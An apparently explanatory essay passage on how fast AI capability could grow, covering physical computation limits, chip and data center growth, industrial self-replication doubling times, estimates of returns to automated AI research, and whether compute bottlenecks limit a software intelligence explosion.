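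In *Universal Limits on Computation*, Krauss and Starkman calculate the most information a civilization could ever process in one place. They imagine that it sends out self-copying machines in every direction at almost the speed of light, and that the machines turn all the matter they meet into radiation and beam it home. Only an eighth of the volume within the horizon is close enough for this to work, and the expansion of the universe reduces the returning radiation to an eighth of its energy on average. The civilization would collect about 3.5 × 10^67 joules. Dividing this by the energy needed to erase a bit at the minimum temperature gives a limit of 1.35 × 10^120 bits.

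Computing where the matter is and sending home only the results would yield about a sixth as much. For comparison, Lloyd's *Computational capacity of the universe* estimates that all the matter in the observable universe can have performed at most about 10^120 operations since the Big Bang.

Krauss and Starkman conclude that Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power, can't continue for more than 600 years, because 400 doublings at 18 months each would multiply computing power by about 10^120. The limit on total computation is still very high. A computer that used all the Sun's power at room temperature could erase about 4 × 10^64 bits in ten billion years, which is less than one part in 10^55 of that limit.

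The calculation assumes that every bit processed uses Landauer's minimum energy, so reversible operations could exceed its result. But Krauss and Starkman get the same figure for the amount of information that the collected energy could store, and that limit applies to reversible computers too. A machine built from everything a civilization could ever gather would therefore have at most about 10^120 bits of memory. The counting argument applies to that machine, so there is a best program for it, which sets a permanent limit on its intelligence. In a universe with constant dark energy, no machine can become arbitrarily intelligent in the strict sense, although one could become far more intelligent than people if the best programs are good enough.

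*The Beginning and the End* (2013) reports that Dyson saved the core of his argument by replacing digital computers with analog ones, but that the scheme fails if the expansion of the universe keeps accelerating. Krauss and Starkman themselves mention a more speculative escape, in which a civilization creates new universes and sends information into them.

A more realistic doubt is that the nature of dark energy is unknown. *Life, the Universe, and almost Everything* (2009) stresses that the fate of intelligence depends on how dark energy behaves over time, though life eventually dies out in most of the possible models. If dark energy grew stronger, the limit on computation would be much lower. If it faded, the minimum temperature could keep falling and Dyson's analog minds might survive. Their intelligence might then grow without limit, but each stored angle would gain only about one bit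 every time the universe doubled in age.

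## How fast a machine could acquire chips, energy and matter

The limit from the counting argument rises when a machine gets more memory, so a system that can buy or build hardware isn't limited to the best program for its current chips. But hardware takes time to make, install and power, so the limit can rise only as fast as the supply of hardware allows.

Hutter observed in 2012 that computing was growing both inward, by using the same matter better, and outward, by using more matter. Both kinds of growth continue, and recent data show roughly how much each contributes.

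### Growth in 2026

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024, according to Epoch AI. That is 2.5-fold growth a year, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Growth may have slowed further, but the evidence isn't statistically significant, and any slowdown could reflect a lull before the next generation of chips.

Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The measure of agent capacity also accounts for memory and communication between chips. Each unit of raw computing power therefore became almost 1.8 times as useful for running agents, which is inward growth.

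The largest AI data centers now use as much power as a city such as San Diego, which uses about 800 megawatts on average. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle first in November, with about 1,037 megawatts for its computing hardware, followed by Colossus 2 with about 946 megawatts. These estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value only about 80% of the time, so the order could easily be wrong.

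According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since the middle of 2024, and the record for computing capacity every seven. If power is a fair measure of how much hardware a site has, about 70% of the doublings in capacity came from adding hardware. The rest came from computing capacity per watt, which doubled about every 23 months.

Construction plans suggest that the power record may rise more slowly from here. The largest planned site that Epoch AI tracks, Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin, should reach about 2,263 megawatts in the second quarter of 2028. Growth from 1,037 megawatts to that level implies a doubling time of about 16 months. However, Epoch AI includes a planned site only once construction has started, and companies have built the largest sites in under two years, so they could still build a bigger one by then.

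### Delays in building hardware

A one-gigawatt data center uses as much electricity as around a million US homes, and power is one of the main constraints on new sites. Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) counts more than 350 projects announced since early 2021 for campuses that need over 100 megawatts. Developers of the largest ones intend to build and run their own off-grid power supply. This lets them avoid waiting for a grid connection, but they have to build power plants as well as data centers.

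Epoch AI assumes that a data center starts operating 150 days after its roof is finished, because the interior must be fitted out and the racks and networks installed. If the cooling or power equipment isn't ready by then, the wait is longer.

Other parts of the supply chain have very different delays. The figures for models, chips and factories come from Davidson and colleagues, and the last row comes from Ord:

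| Step | Time it takes now |
|---|---|
| Start printing a new chip design | weeks |
| Train a new leading AI model | about 3 months |
| Print as many AI chips as already exist | about 12 months |
| Build one of the largest data centers | under 2 years |
| Build a new chip factory | years |
| Design a successor to EUV lithography | decades |

Factories print the finest patterns on chips with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography. Better EUV machines take less time to develop than a successor to EUV would, but the manufacturer, ASML, must still build them and chipmakers must install them before they can be used.

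A delay doesn't necessarily reduce the growth rate, because companies can work on many projects at once. Suppose the total stock of chips grows 2.5-fold a year and each chip waits six months between its sale and its first use. About 37% of the chips are waiting at any time, but the number in use still grows 2.5-fold a year.

Delays matter much more in a feedback loop, because they add to the time each generation takes. A factory has to make a better chip before an AI system can use it to design the next one, however many projects run at once.

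Money limits outward growth too. Investment in AI data centers, hardware and networking was 1.4% of US GDP in the first quarter of 2026, up from 0.7% before the AI boom. Six more doublings would take that share to about 90%. Long before that, growth in spending would have to slow to the pace of the whole economy. So AI hardware can keep growing this fast for long only if it gets much cheaper or the economy grows much faster.

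### Two hardware loops and three explosions

The chip technology loop could make hardware cheaper, and the chip production loop could make the economy grow faster. Davidson and colleagues combine these with the software loop to describe three kinds of intelligence explosion:

| Kind of explosion | What AI automates | Longest delay in the loop | Chance that progress accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|
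| Software | AI research | months, to train a model | about 50% |
| AI-technology | AI research and chip research | many months, to print new chips | about 75% |
| Full-stack | all of that, plus the physical work of making chips | years, to build factories | about 90% |

The percentages are rough judgments and leave out human obstacles such as regulation and war. They increase down the table partly because each row adds another loop to those in the rows above.

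The hardware loops also look strong on their own. Historically, each doubling of the inputs to hardware research has produced roughly five doublings of the computing power a dollar buys. Those inputs included more than researchers' thinking, so adding only AI labor would achieve less, and returns may fall as chips approach physical limits. In chip production, twice as many robots and factories can build twice as many new ones, and any improvement in the robots raises output further, unless raw materials become much harder to get.

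A full-stack explosion is the most likely of the three loops to accelerate, but it would start the slowest because each round includes building factories.

Davidson and colleagues expect the loops to start in the order the table lists them. AI companies can automate software research first because all of it happens on computers and the companies have direct access to their own data and working methods. Chip research is harder to automate because the tasks are more varied, specialists often pass on their knowledge in person, and some experiments are physical. Chip production comes last because it needs advanced robots.

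An earlier loop would probably keep running when a later one started, and might even recover from a stall, because new chips make new software improvements possible. Davidson and colleagues find three sequences fairly plausible:

- **Gradual:** software and chip technology aren't enough for acceleration. A full-stack explosion begins at about the pace of AI progress in 2020–2024 and eventually becomes extremely fast.
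- **Bumpy:** software improves rapidly by about three orders of magnitude and then slows down. Further acceleration has to wait for hardware.
- **Rapid:** software improves by six orders of magnitude or more within months. The resulting AI then shortens the hardware delays, so the later explosions start quickly.

The bumpy and rapid sequences differ mainly in whether software progress stalls before AI is good enough to speed up factory building, and nobody knows how good it would have to be.

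### How quickly could an industry copy itself?

The speed of a full-stack explosion depends on how long an automated industry takes to double. *The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025), a rough research note, estimates this doubling time in two ways. It assumes today's physical technology and plenty of AI systems that can control machines as well as people control their bodies.

The first estimate starts from US manufacturing, whose physical capital is worth about twice what the sector adds in value each year. If all that value took the form of new factories and machines, the capital would double in about two years. Davidson and Hadshar think better management by AI could shorten this by a factor of two to four, to a year or less.

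Their second estimate is of how soon a robot could pay for itself. A US manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works day and night, as well as the best workers do, might produce six times as much, or $240,000 a year. If it costs $100,000, it pays for itself in five months. But that price applies only if the factories already exist. Adding the cost of building new ones, and the extra cost of building them quickly, raises the estimate to one or two years. Savings on human labor then lower it to about one year.

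The second method is weak, as Davidson and Hadshar partly acknowledge by giving it less weight. A robot's work is worth a human wage only while robots are scarce, and a robot that has earned back its purchase price hasn't yet made the mines, power plants and machine tools needed to build a second one.

By Binder's (2026) figures in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, a $30,000 robot that replaces a $30-an-hour worker around the clock pays for itself in six weeks. He estimates that a fully automated economy would still take about a year to double.

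Binder's estimate comes from input-output tables, in which the US government records what each of 402 industries buys from the others. Companion tables list the buildings and equipment each industry needs. Binder assumes that robots and chips replace human workers, then uses a method of John von Neumann's to find the fastest rate at which all the necessary industries could grow together. Their output must cover the materials they use up, replace worn-out equipment, and provide the extra equipment for the next round of growth.

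The simplest case is a single industry in which each dollar of equipment produces 70 cents' worth of new equipment per year, after subtracting repairs. If the industry continuously reinvests everything it produces, it doubles in about a year. With 402 industries, the calculation also involves finding the right mix, since extra steel is useless without the electricity to shape it.

Binder's result isn't very sensitive to the price of robots. Even if robots and chips cost ten times as much, growth would hardly change, because they are a small part of total output. Other assumptions matter more:

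- With construction delays, doubling takes longer than a year but well under two years.
- If people consume half of the output, it takes 20 months.
- If the economy gives up fossil fuels at today's production costs, it takes closer to two years.

All these figures describe an automated economy that already has the right mix of industries, which today's economy lacks. Binder estimates that total production would take several years to double at first, and that electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again.

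Some tasks might also be hard to automate. Binder replies that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers, since everyone else could move to that task. At one doubling a year, this would take a little over four years. But the argument holds only if most people could learn the remaining task, which is doubtful if it is, say, repairing lithography machines.

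Raw materials seem a smaller problem. Mining makes up only about 1% of economic output, so even large cost increases would do little to slow growth. Cheap oil would run out after the economy had grown severalfold, but other energy sources could replace it. Governments could forbid the expansion, though Binder expects some country would allow it and become much richer than the rest.

### Evidence from real factories

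*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) studies what would happen if demand for useful robots suddenly became huge. It assumes that people run the expansion and leaves out robots building robots, so its figures describe the start of the process.

Manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, and production was doubling every six months. That rate is an unreliable guide to future growth, because the numbers are tiny and most buyers want the robots for research or marketing. The robotic arm industry is mature and makes about 570,000 arms a year, and its production takes about eight years to double.

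Factories can expand much faster under the pressure of war. Annual growth in US fighter plane production rose from 1.25-fold to 2.8-fold during the Second World War. Even so, the United States took four years to build a synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing.

With unlimited funding, new robot factories would take six to nine months to build in China and two years or more in most Western countries. The scarcest parts are high-precision reducers, the gears that let a small motor move a heavy limb. The world makes enough of them for about 500,000 humanoid robots a year if no other product uses any.

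Denain and Rivière think that if demand for humanoid robots took off at the end of 2027, producing 1.5 to 3 million a year by the end of 2030 would be clearly achievable, and 5 to 10 million would be plausible. Ten million a year would require about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas. If production then doubled every year, manufacturers would need about seven more years to make a billion robots, which is fewer than the number of people who do physical work today.

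These findings are compatible with a one-year doubling time later on, but they make a sudden start unlikely. An industrial explosion would probably begin with several years of building factories and parts suppliers. (Davidson and Hadshar think that AI could meanwhile raise physical output about tenfold by directing human workers and managing firms better, though this too would take time.)

### How fast the doublings could become

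Later doublings could take less time, because products usually get cheaper to make as an industry produces more of them. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the number of robots would double between one and five times before the cost of making a robot halved. Each time the cost halved, the growth rate would double.

They also estimate that 5% of the sunlight reaching the Earth could power 10^14 humanoid robots, if each used as much power as a human body. Companies have made fewer than 100,000 so far, so there is room for about 30 doublings. The total time depends heavily on how fast costs fall, as the following cases show. In each one, the first doubling takes a year:

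| Change in doubling time | Time for 30 doublings |
|---|---|
| None | 30 years |
| Halves after every 5 doublings | about 10 years |
| Halves after every 3 doublings | about 6 years |
| Halves after every 3, but never below 6 weeks | about 8 years |

A rat population takes about six weeks to double in good conditions, and fruit flies can double in about a day. Davidson and Hadshar use both animals to argue that robot industries might eventually double in days or weeks. The animals show that complicated machinery can copy itself quickly. But fruit flies eat food that other organisms have made, while an industry has to start from rock and sunlight and build things that flies can't, such as chip factories.

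Davidson and Hadshar note that their calculation considers only robots, and that growth could be slower if some other essential equipment gets cheaper more slowly. The one-year estimate rests on measured industrial data, while doubling times of days come mostly from an analogy with biology.

### Beyond the solar system

Once machines had used up the solar system's energy and matter, they would have to travel to get more. Nothing moves faster than light, so the radius of the region they could reach would grow at most at the speed of light, and its volume at most as the cube of time.

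To double its volume, a sphere needs a radius about 26% larger. At light speed, a sphere with a radius of 10 light years therefore doubles in 2.6 years, and one with a radius of 1,000 light years doubles in 260. Slower ships take proportionally longer:

| Radius in light years | Next doubling at light speed | Next doubling at a tenth of light speed | Signal from center to edge and back |
|---|---|---|---|
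| 4.2 (the nearest star) | 1.1 years | 11 years | 8.4 years |
| 10 | 2.6 years | 26 years | 20 years |
| 1,000 | 260 years | 2,600 years | 2,000 years |

An industry that doubled every year couldn't keep up that pace even while expanding to the nearest stars. In the growth equation, cubic growth corresponds to p = 2/3, so it has no ceiling of its own, but each doubling takes 1.26 times as long as the one before. Beyond roughly a thousand light years, growth would be slower than cubic, because most of the galaxy's stars lie in a thin disk. Once the sphere within reach is wider than the disk is thick, the number of stars in it grows only as the square of time.

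The galaxy has about 200 billion stars. Multiplying the Sun's resources by 200 billion would take about 38 doublings, or 38 years at one doubling a year, but light takes tens of thousands of years to cross the galaxy. Ord concludes that if a galactic superintelligence would be more intelligent than one built around a single star, reaching that level would take a very long time.

A machine that large would be even less able to think quickly as a single system than a computer the size of the Earth's orbit. If its radius were 1,000 light years, the center would wait 2,000 years for a reply from the edge. If each round of improvement took three months, a system at the center could complete 8,000 rounds in that time. The system at the edge would have developed separately all the while, and its answer might no longer be relevant to the center.

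Signal delay also limits how much of the machine can work on an urgent problem. If the center has a year to answer a new question, only parts of the machine within half a light year can receive the question and reply in time. The Sun is the only star in that region, so machines around other stars could help only if they had already worked on the question and sent their results. Those machines would be more useful for problems that are not urgent and that divide into independent parts, such as searching an enormous number of possible proofs.

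## Estimates of the returns to AI research

On a fixed stock of chips, the software loop would speed up only if AI's capacity for research grew faster than the difficulty of finding the next improvement. Economists have a standard model of this, and several researchers have tried to estimate its main parameter from past data.

### Jones's equation

The economist Charles Jones published the model in 1995 to explain long-run economic growth. Its central equation is

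dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

where A is the level of technology (here, the efficiency of AI software), L is the amount of research labor, and δ is a constant. The other two parameters describe how research becomes less productive:

- **λ** captures duplicated effort. Doubling the number of researchers working at the same time multiplies the speed of progress by 2^λ. If λ is 0.5, twice as many researchers make progress only 1.41 times as fast.
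- **β** captures ideas getting harder to find. If the number of researchers stays the same, each doubling of A divides the percentage growth rate by 2^β.

If β is positive and the number of researchers is constant, technology grows slower than exponentially. Jones suggested that technology had nevertheless grown exponentially because it supported a growing population, which supplied more researchers.

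As Ord explains, recent models of AI get much faster growth from this equation by letting machines supply the labor. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so L is proportional to A. The factor L^λ then contributes A^λ, and the equation becomes

dA/dt = kA^(1+λ−β)

The growth exponent p is therefore 1 + λ − β. It exceeds 1 exactly when λ is greater than β, that is, when r = λ/β is greater than 1.

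When research labor grows at a steady rate, efficiency eventually grows r times as fast, so it doubles r times whenever cumulative research doubles. Researchers can therefore estimate r without knowing λ or β, by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research.

### Two cases

Suppose that AI researchers never duplicate each other's work (λ = 1) and that the first doubling of efficiency takes a month.

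If r is 0.7, then β is 1.43 and p is 0.57. Each doubling needs 2.7 times as much research as the one before, but only twice as many AI researchers are available, so each doubling takes 1.35 times as long as the last. Efficiency still grows 46-fold in the first year, but only about fourfold in the second.

If r is 1.4, then β is 0.71 and p is 1.29. Each doubling of efficiency needs 1.64 times as much research as the one before, but twice as many AI researchers are working on it, so it takes 0.82 times as long. Efficiency grows a thousandfold in less than five months and becomes infinite after 5.6 months. The 43rd doubling, which would bring the total gain to about 13 orders of magnitude, would take about 11 minutes. Nobody can train a new AI system that quickly, so the generation time would start to limit progress long before then.

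Progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1, but the pace also depends on λ. If r is 1.4 and λ is 0.5, each doubling takes 0.91 times as long as the last, and efficiency becomes infinite after 10.6 months instead of 5.6.

In both cases the number of AI researchers grows, but the individual researchers don't become more intelligent. Ord therefore calls this a labor explosion, and points out that nobody has yet properly modeled an *intelligence* explosion. He regards the labor explosion as something of a lower bound, because AI researchers could also make their successors more intelligent, and presumably would when that helped more than adding researchers.

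### Evidence from past research

The best-known evidence on β is a 2020 paper by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and two colleagues. According to *From Grind to Grasp* (2026), they found that research effort rose while research productivity fell across a range of industries, products and firms. In their most famous example, keeping up the regular doubling of computer chip density took more than 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s.

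This finding shows only that β is positive, though people often cite it as a reason to doubt an intelligence explosion. Ideas got much harder to find, but chip density still doubled about 20 times over those four decades, while research effort doubled just over four times. So r, the number of density doublings per doubling of research effort, was close to 5. This didn't lead to an explosion because the chips weren't doing the research. In the economy as a whole, income per person has grown more slowly than research effort, which implies an r below 1.

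For software, the main estimates come from Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho of Epoch AI, who compared the growth of efficiency in several fields with the growth in the number of researchers. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson used these estimates in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) to judge whether a software loop would accelerate. The last column below shows what each value would imply if AI did all the research and λ were 1:

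| Field | Central estimate of r | Length of each doubling compared with the last |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 | 1.19 times |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | 0.94 times |
| Computer vision | 1.4 | 0.82 times |
| Reinforcement learning (use of data) | 1.6 | 0.77 times |
| Boolean satisfiability, which includes 3-SAT | 3.5 | 0.61 times |

Most of the estimates are above 1, but they are very uncertain. For computer vision, which Eth and Davidson consider the most relevant of the five, the 90% range runs from 0.8 to 2.4, so the data fit both a loop that speeds up and one that slows down. The data also measure the computing power needed to *train* a vision system, but the number of AI researchers that fit on a fixed stock of chips depends on the computing power needed to *run* each one.

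Eth and Davidson also make a rough estimate for algorithms in general. In a study of many families of algorithms, the median family became 28% more efficient per year on large problems. The number of US programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7% a year, so r would be around 4. Eth and Davidson advise treating this estimate with great caution, and it does depend heavily on using the median. Close to half of the families hardly improved at all, so r for one of those would be near zero.

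For AI software, their best guess is that r is between 1 and 4. This includes an upward adjustment for two kinds of progress that are mostly missing from the data: improvements made after the main training run, and new abilities. They judge, without measurements, that each could as much as double r. They then lower the range to between 0.5 and 2 because past researchers had ever more computing power, which a software loop on fixed hardware would lack.

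### The trouble with counting researchers

Measuring research input by the number of researchers could make estimates of r too low or too high. If a fast-growing field takes in less able people, headcount grows faster than the real research input, and the estimate is too low. If researchers get more computing power for experiments every year, headcount grows more slowly than the real input, and the estimate is too high.

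*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) instead counts researchers, experiments and AI labor together, weighting each by its share of research spending. Suppose that every year software efficiency triples, the number of researchers doubles, and computing power for experiments grows 3.3-fold. Counting only the researchers gives an r of 1.6. Counting experiments as well gives an r of 1.1, if researchers account for a third of spending and experiments for the rest.

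AI companies publish little about these spending shares, so Cunningham and colleagues assume for simplicity that software efficiency and total research input both triple every year. This makes r equal to 1, exactly on the threshold. But the estimates of software progress they list range from 1.5-fold a year for small training runs to 10-fold for AI software as a whole. If research input still tripled every year, r would be between 0.4 and 2.1.

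Past data also come from human researchers, and λ could be quite different for copies of an AI system because they may tend to have the same ideas. The futurist Ramez Naam argues in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that running more agents in parallel solves many problems faster but does little to help them solve harder ones. If β were 0.71, lowering λ from 1 to 0.5 would reduce r from 1.4 to 0.7, and the loop would slow down instead of speeding up.

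Naam concedes that there have been few experiments on this. People widely credit a large swarm of agents with OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. That is good evidence that swarms can do very hard things, but it doesn't show how much worse a swarm half the size would have done, which is what λ measures.

### How strong is the loop today?

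Eth and Davidson ask what would happen if AI did all the research. People still do a good deal of it, so better software currently adds less to research than it would in a fully automated loop. Cunningham and colleagues measure the strength of the present loop by multiplying three quantities:

1. r, which they take to be 1.
2. The gain in AI capabilities from more efficient software. They measure capabilities on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Each doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points.
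3. The gain in research effort from each extra point.

If the product is above 1, progress accelerates even if outside inputs such as human labor or chips don't grow. With r at 1, acceleration requires that 4.5 extra points double the amount of research, which is roughly 15% more research per point.

To see how close AI companies are to this, Cunningham and colleagues compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. The earlier model had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. In 2026, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, so the strength of the loop is about 0.56.

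In September 2026, Naam published a much more pessimistic estimate in a guest post on the blog Noahpinion. He calculated that the loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, which puts its present strength between 0.1 and 0.2 if the threshold is 1. His main reason is that improving AI meets diminishing returns at every step, and these losses compound. For example, if three steps each pass on 55% of a gain, only 17% of it remains at the end.

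The two results are easier to reconcile than they look. The top row of this table uses Cunningham and colleagues' own inputs, and the other rows replace one or two of them with alternatives that they mention:

| Growth of software efficiency | Gain over 16 ECI points | Strength of the loop |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold a year | 4-fold for all research | 0.56 |
| 3-fold a year | 2-fold for all research | 0.28 |
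| 3-fold a year | 4-fold, but only for the third of spending that goes to people | 0.19 |
| 3-fold a year | 2-fold, but only for that third | 0.09 |
| 10-fold a year | 4-fold for all research | 1.2 |

A fourfold gain is very likely too high, as Cunningham and colleagues say themselves, and METR's survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4-fold to twofold. Applying the gain to all research also overstates its effect, because faster engineers don't make experiments run faster. Correcting for both problems gives a strength close to Naam's. But the bottom row, which differs from the top one only in using a higher estimate of software progress, is already above the threshold. That row may overstate the strength, since research inputs have probably also grown faster than threefold a year recently. Nobody can yet measure the loop well enough to say whether its strength is above or below 1, although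 most of these inputs put it below.

### Objections to Naam's calculation

An average over the past year and a half may be a poor guide to the next year and a half. AI was almost useless for research for years and then became useful quite suddenly, so the latest point of ECI has probably added more than the average point. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is rising. In a note on their paper, METR (2026) calls the calibration "very loose" and says it can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The effect of better AI on the speed of research is the least certain link.

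Naam also cites OpenAI's data showing that its models can reliably finish only short research tasks on their own. This is evidence that AI research isn't fully automated yet, but it doesn't show what the returns will be once it is. Naam expects AI to improve itself autonomously at some point, but he doubts that this would lead to runaway growth without a major conceptual breakthrough, because diminishing returns would remain even if AI did all the work. They would remain, but r already includes them, and it can still be above 1, as it was for chips.

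The same reply applies to the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas. According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, they found that each unit of AI progress takes more resources than the last and concluded that ideas in AI are probably getting harder to find. This makes an explosion less likely, but whether it prevents one depends on the size of β compared with λ.

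Naam's argument that AI progress shows no sign of acceleration has also weakened. METR has since studied Anthropic's internal data and guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of a recent acceleration at the company.

Finally, AI could greatly speed up research even if the loop is too weak to sustain itself, meaning that r times everything else stays below 1. If outside inputs keep growing steadily, a loop of strength s makes progress 1/(1 − s) times as fast as those inputs alone would. At Naam's 0.1 to 0.2, progress is 11% to 25% faster. At 0.56, it is more than twice as fast, and at 0.9 it would be ten times as fast.

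### Several loops at once

AI can speed up other kinds of research besides software research. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models a network of research sectors in which progress in one makes the others more productive, along with an economic loop in which higher output funds more research. In this model, growth becomes explosive if the loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns, even if no single loop is.

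For example, suppose that doubling software efficiency multiplies the speed of software progress by 2^0.6 and the speed of chip progress by 2^0.5, and that doubling chip performance multiplies the speed of chip progress by 2^0.6 and the speed of software progress by 2^0.5. Either one alone has a growth exponent of 0.6, so each doubling takes longer than the last. If both double together, the speed of each is multiplied by 2^0.6 × 2^0.5 = 2^1.1. The pair has a growth exponent of 1.1, so growth is singular.

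In one simulation, fully automating software research and just 5% of the work in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years. Estimates of r for software alone may therefore understate AI progress as a whole. But the singularity depends on the equations being continuous, and it would disappear if each round of improvement took some minimum time.

### Why r may not stay above 1

Since a fixed stock of chips can support only a limited level of ability, r must fall to zero as software approaches that limit. Eth and Davidson accept this, but see no good reason to think the limit lies just above the level of the first AI systems that can do all AI research. They add that the sooner such systems arrive, the less r will have fallen by then.

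How far an explosion could go depends on how quickly r declines. If r starts at 1.4 and falls by 0.05 with each doubling of efficiency, it reaches 1 after eight doublings, when software is 256 times as efficient as at the start. If it falls by only 0.01 per doubling, it reaches 1 after 40 doublings, when software is about a trillion times as efficient. Researchers would find it very hard to distinguish these two cases using early measurements.

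r could also fall long before software reached any fundamental limit. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent that improves an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples. The low-hanging fruit goes quickly, and progress then depends on whether anyone can reach the rest. In a METR test on speeding up the training of a small language model, AI agents found cheap improvements at first, but their gains nearly stopped once a run had cost a few thousand dollars.

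The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel uses the same idea to argue for rapid progress. He thinks AI research resembles the kind of mathematics that AI suddenly became extremely good at, where great persistence turns up a lot of low-hanging fruit. He may well be right about the next few years. But even many easy improvements would raise r only until they ran out, unless better AI could also find the harder ones.

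Cunningham and colleagues describe two ways in which such a "growth spurt" could end:

- **Some parts have low ceilings.** If the low-level code that runs a calculation on a chip already uses 50% of the chip's capacity, nobody can make it more than twice as efficient.
- **Other parts don't improve.** Suppose that training a system involves two processes that each use half of the computing power. If AI makes one of them a thousand times as efficient and can't improve the other, the total cost falls only by about half.

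Software efficiency could also accelerate while a lack of suitable data kept broader abilities improving at an ordinary pace. In that case r would be above 1, but it would measure the returns in software efficiency rather than in broader abilities.

Between 2012 and 2022, the efficiency of computer vision doubled about every nine months, or 13 times, which is a gain of four orders of magnitude. Forethought estimates that AI software could improve by about 12 more orders of magnitude. Even a perfect estimate of r from those ten years would therefore have to hold over a range three times as large as the one it came from.

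## Evidence on whether computing power, time and data hold research back

Most estimates of r, the returns to AI research, assume that research needs only AI labor. But AI researchers find out what works mainly by running experiments, which need computing power. If thinking can't replace experiments, adding AI researchers to a fixed stock of chips soon achieves little. They can plan each experiment better, but only up to a point. After that, progress slows because finding new ideas takes more and more experiments.

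### How easily thought replaces experiments

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. If computing power becomes 1% cheaper relative to labor, a company that minimizes its costs will use about σ% more computing power per worker. Economists call the inputs substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. When σ is constant, research effort F is

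F = [aK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−a)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

K is the computing power available for experiments and L is research labor, both scaled so that today's level is 1. The weight a is computing power's share of research spending today. At σ = 1 the formula becomes K^a × L^(1−a).

Suppose that AI raises labor a thousandfold while K stays at 1, and that a is one half. With substitutes, say σ = 2, research effort is (0.5 + 0.5 × √1000)², or about 266 times today's. With complements, say σ = 0.5, it is 1/(0.5 + 0.5/1000), or just under 2. The table adds other values of σ and another thousandfold increase in labor:

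| σ | Effort with 1,000 times the labor | Effort with 1,000,000 times the labor | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 266 | about 250,000 | none |
| 1 | 32 | 1,000 | none |
| 0.83 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| 0.7 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out what this means for the software loop once AI can do everything that human researchers do:

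- If σ is above 1, the loop accelerates when r is above 1, as it would if experiments didn't matter.
- If σ is exactly 1, r multiplied by labor's share of research spending has to be above 1.
- If σ is below 1, research effort has a maximum, so the loop keeps accelerating only if ideas get *easier* to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu find this implausible, because human researchers alone could then cause an explosion.

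### Evidence from four AI companies

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the choices that OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek made between 2014 and 2024. They had 27 observations, each for one company in one year. Staff numbers came from a business database, wages from financial statements and job postings, the price of computing power from chip rental rates, and the size of training runs from Epoch AI. The companies don't publish how much computing power they use for experiments, so Whitfill and Wu assumed it was always a third of what they used for training, because a news report gave that ratio for OpenAI's spending in 2024.

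They then measured how much computing power per employee rose as wages rose relative to the price of computing power. They estimated σ = 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, or 0.66 after allowing for guesswork in the data. By this estimate, labor and computing power are strong substitutes.

Their other version replaces raw computing power with the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models. This gave σ = −0.10, with standard errors of 0.18 and 0.42. A negative σ makes no sense in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra labor is useless without extra experiments.

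A made-up example shows how the same history can support both results. Suppose wages rise tenfold relative to the price of computing power, while the largest training runs grow a thousandfold. A company with a constant staff also uses a thousand times as much computing power for experiments as before. Since 1,000 is 10³, σ for computing power is 3. But a full-size experiment costs 100 times as much relative to wages, and the company still runs as many of them per employee. It hasn't replaced any of them with labor, so σ for experiments is 0.

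Whitfill and Wu trust the data behind the higher estimate more. They also point out that if the version with raw computing power were right, adding the size of training runs to the regression shouldn't have changed the answer, but the answer changed completely. The version with full-size experiments has a serious flaw, though, because it assumes that experiments always get a third as much computing power as training, which makes the number of full-size experiments the same every year. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong if the true ratio has changed a lot.

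The higher estimate is also sensitive to the choice of data and method. Using only the years from 2020 on lowers it to 1.49 (standard error 0.67), and calculating the price of computing power differently lowers it to 0.89 (standard error 0.10). Whitfill and Wu describe these results as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below the threshold. The practical difference might still be small for a long time, because at σ = 0.89 and equal shares, research effort could rise more than 300-fold. The study covers four companies and relies on a lot of guesswork, so it is weak evidence in either direction.

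### Do experiments have to keep growing?

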